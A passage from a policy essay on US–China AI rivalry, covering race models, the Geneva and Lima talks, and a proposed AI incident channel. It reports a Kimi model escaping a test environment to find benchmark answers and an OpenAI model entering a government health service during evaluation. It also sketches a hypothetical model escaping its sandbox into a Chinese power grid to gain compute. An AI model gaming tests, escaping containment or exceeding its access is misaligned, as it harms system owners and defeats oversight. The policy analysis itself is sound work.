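The cut doubled the model's failures, from 9.5% of tasks to 19%, but the released version kept about five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3. Moonshot said it made the cut because it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models can do, and the results are consistent with that. The uncut version would have beaten DeepSeek's model, which has the highest score of any open model on this test, while the released version falls just below it. Moonshot gave up rather little, because somebody looking for a free model to hack with could already download DeepSeek's.

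Removing training material is also a weak safeguard in an open-weight model. A skilled user can train the missing material back in, and Moonshot cannot recall downloaded copies. The developer of a closed model can at least refuse requests and ban accounts. Removing the material was cautious, but publishing the weights of a model that solves 81% of the tasks arguably outweighed that caution.

Moonshot had other reasons to look responsible. In August, Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment and gone online to find the answers to a benchmark. A month earlier, the White House had accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) describes the announcement as coming amid growing fears about AI-powered cyberattacks. The cut in hacking ability could still be genuine. If outside pressure contributed to it, that is mildly encouraging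 for anyone who wants more restraint from Chinese companies.

The episode disproves the claim that Chinese developers never give up capability for safety, which is a blunt version of the race argument. It is much weaker evidence about China as a country. Moonshot presented the cut as its own decision, did not similarly reduce coding or research skills, and did not commit to repeating the cut in its next model. A developer would give up far more by accepting a limit on training more capable models than by losing a few points on a hacking test. One company's restraint also can't do much while a domestic competitor offers the same ability.

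### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, disputes that the United States and China are racing toward the same goal. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026), Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". This argument is compatible with fierce commercial competition and with a Chinese government that wants a strong AI industry. Ó hÉigeartaigh denies only that China has set out to build superintelligence first and use it to dominate the world.

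Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) support this view in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They find neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they see no obvious public sign that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence before Washington. Such signs are easier to find in the United States, where a commission that advises Congress on China called in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which Rendall and colleagues compare with earlier interest groups that had privileged information and exaggerated foreign threats. They also point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip sales to China, which would be odd if the government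 believed it was in a race for survival.

Rendall and colleagues worry that the story could become true, because Chinese leaders may feel compelled to race for a decisive advantage if they conclude that America is doing so. They see three dangers in such a race: the United States could lose it, it could lead to war, or people could lose control of the winning AI.

Some evidence points the other way. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence that could improve itself. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has long described AGI as the company's aim. China's 2017 national plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and in January 2025 state-backed investors set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). The Wall Street Journal reported soon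 afterwards that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials also celebrate the industry's successes. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* promoted Kimi K3 as close to the world's leading closed models.

Wu's speech is the best of this evidence, because he names superintelligence outright. But he was describing a company's ambition, and nobody treats similar statements by American executives as government policy. The state fund is small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that the largest American technology companies spent on equipment in 2025, and the government's "AI Plus" plan is mainly about using AI across the economy. The public record shows a government that wants to lead in AI and companies that want to build superintelligence, but no state programme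 to build it first and dominate. A secret programme might leave the same public record, though China's small share of the world's chips would make a large one hard to run.

Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that China isn't racing, the race argument could still hold, because it depends only on Chinese developers continuing when American ones stop.

But the way Chinese developers have kept close to American ones weakens the argument. If Moonshot and its competitors advance partly by learning from American models and methods, an American pause would slow them too, because they would have less to learn from. The earlier calculation, in which a six-month American pause turns a three-month lead into a three-month deficit, assumes that Chinese progress would continue at full speed. It is hard to say how much that progress would slow, because Moonshot has always had a stronger American model ahead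 of it.

### A model of racing and safety

The prisoner's dilemma gives each country only two choices, restraint or racing. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model several teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and choose how careful to be. Each team has a skill $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and picks a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest $c - s$ wins. Its AI is safe with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

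A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets $1 - e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. At $e = 0$ the team doesn't care who wins, while at $e = 1$ it regards a rival's safe win as no better than a disaster.

Suppose that there are two teams, that each knows the other's skill, and that one leads by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the trailing team can win only by going below $s - \Delta$, which is worth slightly less than $s - \Delta$ to it. Letting the leader win is worth $(1-e)s$. The trailing team therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

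$$(1-e)s \ge s - \Delta, \quad\text{which means}\quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it sets its safety level at this limit, or at 1 if the limit is above 1. It takes full precautions only when its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

Suppose, for example, that full precautions would delay a developer by six months and that the United States leads by three months, so that $\Delta = 0.5$. With complete enmity, the American developer has time for only half of the precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Either a six-month lead or half as much enmity would bring the chance down to zero.

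What the teams know about each other also matters. If neither knows anyone's skill, even its own, both choose $s = \mu/2e$, or 1 if that is higher. If each knows only its own skill, it chooses $c/(1+e)$, again up to 1. Averaging over all the skills the teams might have gives these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Range of skill $\mu$ | Enmity $e$ | Neither skill known | Each knows its own | Both skills known |
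|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own skill nor their rival's. A team that knows it is weak cuts precautions to stay in contention, and a leader that sees a rival close behind does the same. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that knowledge makes a race more dangerous. In the second row, though, the risk is lower when teams know both their own skill and their rival's than when they know only their own, because a leader that can see it is well ahead has room to be careful.

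A larger $\mu$ means that skill matters more relative to precautions, so a team gains less by skimping on them. Adding teams increases the risk. With $\mu = 2$, complete enmity and no knowledge of skill, two teams take full precautions, whereas five would each choose a safety level of 0.4 and face a 60% chance of disaster. This is worrying because the United States and China each have several serious developers.

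The formula $\Delta/e$ offers some support for the American case for racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it to make AI safe, as the leader in the model does. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the current administration would use a lead that way. They also quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who warn that officials might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind a rival. In the model's terms, those officials have a high $e$, and talk of a struggle for survival could raise it further.

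The model makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the first powerful AI decides the whole outcome, that each team knows how much risk it is taking, and that precautions only slow a team down. It also assumes that skill is fixed, so no team can copy the leader, which fits badly with a Chinese industry that has followed a few months behind American models. Finally, teams in the model can't make agreements. Knowledge of a rival's progress is dangerous when teams can't bind themselves, but two governments would need that knowledge if they wanted to enforce a limit.

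The teams also cannot share safety research, which Rendall and colleagues consider one of the more promising options. No country gains when its rival loses control of an AI, and during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In the model, halving the burden of precautions has the same effect as doubling $\mu$. When enmity is complete and both teams' skills are known, raising $\mu$ from 1 to 2 lowers the risk from 67% to 42%, even though neither side trusts the other more.

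### When checking costs more than building

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes another way competition can reduce safety. Its model covers companies that put AI agents to work, not the United States and China. In the model, the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing power and knowledge accumulate, while the cost of checking the result falls slowly because people have limited time and learn from experience. The gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens. The paper calls work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to check the "Runaway Risk Zone".

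Deploying unchecked AI can then be rational for a company and bad for everyone else. Suppose that checking an agent's work costs $60, and that skipping the check causes an average loss of $40 to the company and $50 to other people. Skipping the check saves the company $20 on average, but society as a whole loses $30. Using a second AI as the checker may not help much, since both systems can miss the same errors.

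The gap could stop growing if human checking became faster or AI checkers became reliable. Friendlier relations between Washington and Beijing would not remove the incentive to skip the check, because a company would skip it even if it wished its competitors well. Catalini and colleagues propose public investment in ways to check AI, along with liability rules that make companies pay for the harm they cause to others. In the example, a company liable for the full $90 would pay the $60 for the check. Either government could introduce such a rule alone, but its companies would bear a cost that foreign competitors might avoid.

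## The Geneva talks of 2024 and the pledge on nuclear weapons

Governments, unlike the teams in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, can talk to each other before they decide how careful to be. On 15 November 2023, when President Joe Biden met President Xi Jinping in Woodside, California, the United States and China first agreed to hold official talks about AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, the two presidents endorsed one sentence on human control of nuclear weapons. The two governments held no more official talks about AI until 2026.

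### From Woodside to Geneva

The two governments described the Woodside agreement differently from the start. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) says the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" through government talks. The Chinese report, Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), says only that the presidents agreed to talk about AI and does not mention risk or safety.

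Some people in Washington had hoped for an immediate result on nuclear command and control, the systems through which leaders direct nuclear forces. One expert quoted in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) thought "even the craziest dictator" could probably agree to keep AI out of these systems. The two countries reached no such agreement at Woodside. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* argues that this was unsurprising because they had hardly discussed military AI before and the United States had already committed to human control. China would have gained nothing new if the United States had repeated that commitment.

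American officials set modest public goals for the Geneva talks. They told reporters that the two sides would compare how they defined "risk" and "safety", and that no joint statement would follow (Han, 2024, *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on 'risks'*). One official ruled out technical collaboration and said "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation", according to CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*.

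The delegations met on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, which also included Commerce Department officials. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. It included officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

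Each government published its own account. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) reported that the Americans had raised concerns about "the misuse of AI", including by China, but it did not specify the misuse. The Chinese account, in a translation by Geopolitechs, called for the United Nations to lead on AI governance and recorded a "stern stance on the U.S. restrictions and pressure". The main restriction Beijing had in mind was export controls on advanced chips.

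The two sides agreed that AI brings opportunities and risks. Neither account contains a shared definition of safety, a list of risks to work on or a date for a second round. Chhabra disclosed the next month that the Chinese delegation had rejected limits on the use of AI in its nuclear forces (The Washington Times, 2024).

### Why there was no second round

A common explanation is that the wrong people met. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) also call the meeting a mismatch.

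The lists of participants only partly support this. China's delegation included the ministries and the regulator that deal with AI companies, and a State Department envoy co-led the American one. A ministry can still send someone who knows little about machine learning. But if the Chinese came to discuss chips and the Americans runaway AI, more engineers would not have solved the problem. Ryan Hass, a former White House official on China, called the meeting "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) and blamed poor diplomatic preparation, which had let each side arrive with its own agenda.

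The two sides disagreed about what AI safety is as well as about the agenda. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thought that loss of control seemed abstract to China's leaders because they were interested mainly in applying AI across the economy. Language may also have contributed to the disagreement, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and China's own AI rules mostly concern the security of information and public order.

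Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts that the Chinese were as uninterested as they seemed. He told the Times that Chinese engineers follow American AI closely, and that China trails at the frontier because it lacks computing power, not because it chose another path. Chinese scientists knew about the extreme risks. That month, The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024) pointed out that some had already joined foreign colleagues in calling for research on them. Perhaps these scientists had little influence on the delegation, or perhaps the delegation found it convenient to call the risks theoretical while asking for chips.

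Sullivan said that Chinese officials "naturally view" an American initiative to limit a capability "as being a trap". This suspicion is reasonable even in the Stag Hunt, where a government that intends to race still gains if its rival holds back. Such a government would therefore propose mutual restraint just as an honest one would, and its rival could not tell from the proposal alone whether it was sincere.

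A government can prove its sincerity by making a concession that an insincere one would refuse. For Beijing, the obvious test of American sincerity was relief from chip controls, which Washington had ruled out before the meeting. American officials suspected that China would use safety talks to obtain that relief. Singer argues that the United States should reject any trade of "chips for safety". A practical reason to be wary of such a trade is that the United States could not take back the chips if China dropped its safety commitment after a year.

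The timing also made cooperation harder. Biden had eight months left in office when the delegations met, and a government has less reason to work on cooperation if it doubts its counterpart will be there next year. Days after Geneva, analysts at RSIS (2024), a Singapore institute, warned that a Trump administration might suspend the talks. Sullivan urged Trump's incoming team to continue the talks, but told the Times that the team "didn't seem particularly interested".

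### One sentence in Lima

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents on 16 November 2024. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) both record "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The American text adds the need to address AI risks, improve AI safety and develop military AI prudently. The Chinese text does not include these points and describes the presidents as promoting "AI for good for all".

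Sullivan writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate. Russia had opposed similar wording in international bodies, so China had to depart from a partner's position to agree. China had also changed its own position since Geneva. When reporters asked Sullivan how that had happened, he replied only that "we did not have this agreement at Woodside" (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024).

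A wider agreement would have required the two governments to agree on what counts as a dangerous model, give up some capability, and verify compliance. Sullivan notes that inspectors can count missiles much more easily than they can judge what an algorithm can do. The nuclear pledge avoided all three difficulties because it covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which neither government appeared to want a machine to make, and nobody proposed verifying compliance.

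The payoffs probably looked something like this, with the American figure first:

| | China keeps human control | China automates |
|---|---|---|
| United States keeps human control | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| United States automates | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The United States does better with human control whatever China does (3 against 2, or 1 against 0), and the same is true for China. Neither has a reason to cheat, so they don't need verification. But in both of the earlier games, a country that is alone in restraining its frontier developers gets 0.

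An obvious objection to such an agreement is that it changes nothing, and MacCarthy and Schonander largely agree. They argue that each government had its own reasons to keep humans in control, and that the two sides only had to negotiate when and where to announce it. Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear Is Just the Tip* adds that the statement is not binding and does not define autonomy.

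Each government's incentives could also change. A government that fears a surprise attack on its leaders may want missiles that can launch without their orders. The Soviet Union built such a system, Dead Hand, which is reportedly still in use, according to The Washington Times. If China or the United States came to want one, the Lima sentence would give the other no way to find out. So the pledge is safe as long as both governments would keep human control without it, but it is weak if either stops wanting that control, which is when a pledge would matter most.

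The pledge also covers only the decision to launch. AI could track the submarines and mobile missiles that a country expects to survive a first strike, or give a president a false warning with minutes to respond. In either case, a person would still decide whether to launch, but might make a much worse decision.

Sullivan's reply is that "you need to start somewhere". He told reporters in Lima that nobody was about to hand nuclear weapons to AI, but he worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in these areas. By that standard, the pledge achieved something, because China publicly accepted a principle it had rejected six months earlier, despite some harm to its relations with Russia. Officials in either military can now cite the pledge against a proposal to automate. However, there is no public evidence that it changed a weapon or a procedure, and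 the talks it was supposed to support did not continue under Trump.

### What the unofficial dialogues achieved

Experts and former officials kept meeting without their governments, in what diplomats call Track 2 talks. One series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brought Chinese and Western scientists together in Beijing in March 2024, two months before Geneva. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and others signed a statement of "red lines", which said that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. The statement also covered systems that seek power or deceive their overseers about these abilities.

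This is far more specific than anything the governments agreed in Geneva or Lima, and it includes loss of control, a risk the Chinese delegation reportedly dismissed. The scientists had an easier task because they could define a limit without having to enforce it or give up anything for it.

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held another dialogue, on AI and national security, since about 2019. R. David Edelman, an American participant, argued in Brookings' podcast that such meetings let experts explore where policies might overlap while governments keep "total deniability". He and Hass, another participant, said both countries worry about AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons in the hands of terrorists or criminals. Hass added that progress was "very jagged" and that whole meetings seemed to achieve nothing. A government that judged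 its own talks by one round may therefore have given up too early.

Unofficial talks can't commit anyone, and Sullivan considers them valuable but no substitute for official ones. Xiao Qian, Edelman's counterpart at Tsinghua, also argued for sustained government dialogue in September 2026 (Xiao, 2026, *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*).

### For and against talking

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a new government dialogue on AI. Two months later, former American officials argued that the talks would serve American security even if they produced no agreement. Jeannette Chu, once the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, said that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going", including its failures. Without it, she argued, the United States would have no chance to learn where China is vulnerable, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI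 dialogue serves US security interests*).

Chu's argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it would also show Chinese officials that at least some Americans value safety talks as a source of intelligence, as sceptics in Beijing already fear. Americans have the same fear about China. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who has co-sponsored a US bill on AI testing, told Semafor that an AI channel with Beijing would probably involve theft of intellectual property.

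Talks that reveal how far the other side has got could also make a race more dangerous, as in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, while shared safety methods would make it less dangerous. What the officials discuss therefore matters more than whether they meet. Singer proposes that the two sides compare how they organise red teams, which try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem. They would not share specialised biological knowledge or the prompts they use to extract sensitive data. Withholding these would reduce the risk of theft, though testers' questions could still reveal something about their models.

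Other critics worry more about bargaining with Beijing than about leaks. According to the Times, Beijing has often won concessions in negotiations by presenting itself as the weaker party, as it did when it joined the World Trade Organization. MacCarthy and Schonander would avoid this danger by having technical officials exchange methods regularly without bargaining. Each government would act on what it learned, and neither would make its own safety measures depend on the other's.

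That is probably the right design for a first round of talks between governments that distrust each other, and it might have kept the Geneva channel open. But it can produce only measures that each government is willing to take alone. These may well include better testing, but not a cap on the training of more powerful models if either government still believes that the other would use the time to overtake it.

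## The Trump–Xi meetings of 2026 and the AI incident channel

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng resumed official US–China talks on AI in September 2026, more than two years after the Geneva talks. Within a week, Trump and Xi had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up the incident channel, a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The channel has a more practical purpose than the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons, but its value depends on details that the two governments had not published by mid-November.

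### From Beijing to New York

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. On the flight home he told reporters that he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails" on AI. Asked what kind, he said, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time" (The Star, *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi*, 2026). The Next Web noted that observers had been waiting for a signed text, but none appeared.

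Specialists disagreed about the value of the visit. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, wrote that the visit had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks between the two countries. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum from Stanford's DigiChina, called the promise of the new channels for dialogue "uncertain". In *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), the Washington think tank CSIS thought that Xi was mainly trying to extend the trade truce and head off new tariffs and export controls. If that is right, Beijing may have cared more about holding AI talks than about their results, because holding them helped keep relations calm.

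Reuters reported the plan for an AI dialogue on 21 July. Chinese state media and commentators saw it as a sign of American weakness. According to Asia Times (2026), they thought Washington wanted talks because China was gaining the upper hand, having just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai. In 2024, American officials suspected that China wanted talks in order to get chips. Each side apparently doubts that the other is simply worried about accidents.

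Bessent and He met in New York on Sunday 20 September, joined by the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. The official Chinese report, published by China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), is mostly about trade and ends with one sentence on AI. China's commerce ministry later described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The Americans came with a proposal for a system of alerts for AI incidents that amount to national security threats, as Stan (2026) recounts in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

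Moving AI into the trade talks solved one of the problems of the Geneva meeting, because Bessent and He are far more senior than the officials who met there. Nobody had to organise a special meeting on AI either, since New York was their governments' eighth round of trade consultations. However, the same officials also bargain over tariffs, so a quarrel about trade could interrupt the AI talks, and either side could be tempted to offer safety measures in exchange for something else. Finance and trade officials are also an odd choice to run an emergency line, which would need people who understand computer intrusions and can reach the military quickly.

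### One agreement in two versions

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. Hours before the main meeting, Trump wrote on social media that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He added that China's position was the same and that "our guardrail is the DOJ", meaning the Justice Department.

The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting is warmer. According to it, Xi told Trump that the two countries could exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and jointly prevent its misuse, and Trump replied that AI "concerns the future of humanity". The White House had not published its own account by the next morning (Stan, 2026, *'Always under human control'*). Trump may well have made that remark, but his post is better evidence of what he was willing to do.

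The White House announced the results late on 25 September and China's State Council followed the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which differ in only a few places.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
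| Its purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | Agreed to establish one for SI incidents | Agreed to establish one for AI incidents |

The texts are so similar that officials from the two governments must have negotiated the wording together. That is an improvement on Woodside and Geneva, after which the governments gave different accounts of the talks. Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, so both governments count New York as the first. One minor difference is that the White House's "by" would also have allowed a meeting in October.

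The disagreement over the name is odder, because the White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (SI). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that statement, but the State Council wrote "AI", as did the state news agency, Xinhua, in *Urgent* (2026). The difference is harmless as long as American officials use "SI" with the broad legal definition of AI that Trump's order kept. If they used it in its more common sense, for systems far beyond human ability, the two governments would have agreed to report different things.

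Neither text limits what a developer may build. The texts are not a formal agreement either, since each government issued its own statement and could withdraw it at will. The American side was wary of going further. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". China's foreign ministry was more welcoming and called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

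### What happened in November

Bessent set out US aims for the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to compare good practice in testing advanced models before their release and in keeping human judgment in command, partly to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is close to what Singer and MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended, an exchange of methods that requires no bargaining. But it was an American agenda, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that China's public summary did not include those subjects.

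Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific summit. Three days earlier, Washington had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The Chinese account has one sentence on AI, in which Xi called for the two countries to guard against its safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control" (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)). It does not mention the incident channel or describe the meeting as the November exchange that both governments had promised.

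It is unclear whether officials held a separate round that month. The governments had not announced a date by 17 November, according to EconoTimes. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the two sides may have counted it as the exchange. If so, the second exchange was part of an hour that also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran, which is too little time to compare how two countries test AI models.

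The delay looks less serious when compared with the Board of Trade, which the leaders created after their May summit to negotiate tariff cuts. The board first met on 13 November, by video, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Both governments wanted the board and know how to negotiate tariffs, yet it took six months to convene, so eight weeks without a working AI channel isn't proof of bad faith. However, the board did have a published task by its first meeting, which was to find about $30 billion of goods on each side for lower tariffs.

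### Bessent's account of a military agreement

On 20 November, the day after Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he counted the agreement among the trip's main achievements. The agreement would be the first between the two presidents on military AI beyond nuclear weapons.

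The Chinese account doesn't confirm what Bessent said on television. Xi's remark about human control could be taken to include weapons, but Xinhua reported it as a general point about AI safety and mentioned no military agreement. In Lima, by contrast, both governments published the same words about nuclear weapons. Bessent was in China with Trump, so he was well placed to know what the two men said, but a senior official's spoken summary is not a text that either country could be held to.

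Bessent also described the agreement in more than one way. He first referred to "any military decisions", which would include a ship's defensive gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles because a sailor would react too slowly. He then spoke of "major military actions" and of launching a "major military operation", which would not cover that gun. The narrower version is much easier for both armed forces to accept, since neither is likely to want a computer to start a war on its own.

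"Involved" is a weak word too. An officer who approves 1,000 computer-chosen targets in one day is involved in every decision but, with less than a minute and a half for each, can't examine many of them. The Lima sentence covers only nuclear weapons, but it requires human "control", which is more than involvement. A useful agreement on other weapons would have to specify what the person must know and how long they have to decide. Verifying it would be even harder, because an outside observer who sees a missile launch can't tell whether a person ordered it.

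### What a working channel needs

Commentators have compared the incident channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". Washington and Moscow agreed to set up that hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and it was actually a pair of teleprinter links. Text gave leaders time to think and reduced the risk of mistranslation. Operators sent test messages every hour to catch faults before a crisis.

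Setting up a hotline does not oblige either side to use it. The United States and the Soviet Union added that duty in a 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war, which required each to notify the other immediately of certain nuclear accidents, mainly over the hotline. The table compares these arrangements with what is public about the AI channel.

| What a channel needs | US–Soviet agreements, 1963 and 1971 | US–China AI channel |
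|---|---|---|
| A definition of an incident | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained event that might detonate a nuclear weapon | No joint definition; Bessent spoke of serious incidents involving a country's own models |
| A threshold for reporting | The event could create a risk of nuclear war | None public; the United States proposed threats to national security |
| Named staff | Each side had to keep the line running continuously and deliver messages promptly to its leader | None public |
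| A procedure for replies | The weapon's owner had to try to make it harmless; either side could ask for information | None public |
| Protection against false reports | None in the texts, but each side had its own radar and satellites | None public |

The hotline proved useful in a case that did not involve a nuclear accident. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the Liberty, and American carriers sent aircraft towards it. Soviet commanders could have mistaken this for the start of an attack, so President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Explaining actions that the other side could misread in this way is probably also the best use for an AI channel.

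AI is harder for an incident channel to cover than nuclear weapons. A government knows where its warheads are, but private companies run frontier models and may be the only ones to know that something has gone wrong. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, while an AI system can be inside a foreign network for weeks before anyone notices, and its victims may then be unable to tell an accident from espionage. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries lack shared criteria for reporting an incident and a common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

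The definition also has to deal with open-weight models. If a criminal in a third country downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro and uses it to attack an American hospital, the incident arguably involves a Chinese model, but neither the Chinese government nor Moonshot would have any way of knowing about it. A duty to report accidents with one's own models therefore suits closed models much better than open ones. For open models, it would be more useful to warn that a model already in circulation has proved more dangerous than its developer thought.

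### An accident in a power grid

Accidents have already come close to what the channel would cover. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during internal training and evaluation in June 2026. The company found no evidence that the model had reached any individual's records. The incident differed from those the channel would cover because Australia is an American ally and the system was not critical.

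Suppose instead that an American developer is testing a new model overnight, and the model escapes from the test environment and gets into the computers of a power company in southern China. It is searching for computing power to finish its task, but it now has access to the controls for a city's electricity. The power company notices the intrusion after two hours. Chinese rules give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious intrusion, so Beijing knows by the third hour that someone using American servers can cut off the city's electricity.

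The developer notices in the eighth hour and shuts the model down. No federal statute on frontier models requires it to notify the federal government. Even the shortest reporting deadlines in California's SB 53 and Senator Warner's bill, 24 and 72 hours, are far too long for an emergency line between governments. Before the United States can warn China, it needs a rule, or at least a standard practice, that its own companies report accidents within an hour or two.

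Even if the company calls at once, an American official has to decide whether the case qualifies. If the threshold is a threat to American national security, it arguably doesn't, because only China's power grid is in danger. So the threshold has to include threats to the country that receives the warning. The official also needs to know whom to contact in Beijing in the middle of the night, and that person needs the authority to pass the message to whoever is considering a response.

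China might well use the channel first, since it noticed the intrusion five hours before the developer did. Bessent has described a channel for countries to report accidents with their own models, but here it would be most valuable for Beijing to send the addresses the intruder is using and ask whether the Americans recognise them. Washington could then find the company, have the model stopped and confirm that it left no copies behind. The 1971 agreement gave each side the right to ask for information about unexplained nuclear incidents, and an AI channel should include the same right for AI incidents.

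Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe Washington's answer, since an attacker would also call the incident an accident. Suppose Chinese officials initially think an attack and an accident are equally likely, and Washington would send a warning after 80 percent of accidents. If Washington would also send that warning in 80 percent of attacks, as a cover story, receiving it should not change the officials' 50 percent estimate of an attack.

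Now suppose that the message has to include technical details that let the power company find the intruder and lock it out. An attacker who handed these over would lose the access it had worked for, so perhaps it would do so in only 10 percent of cases. The chance that the intrusion is an attack then falls to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.8} \approx 11\%.$$

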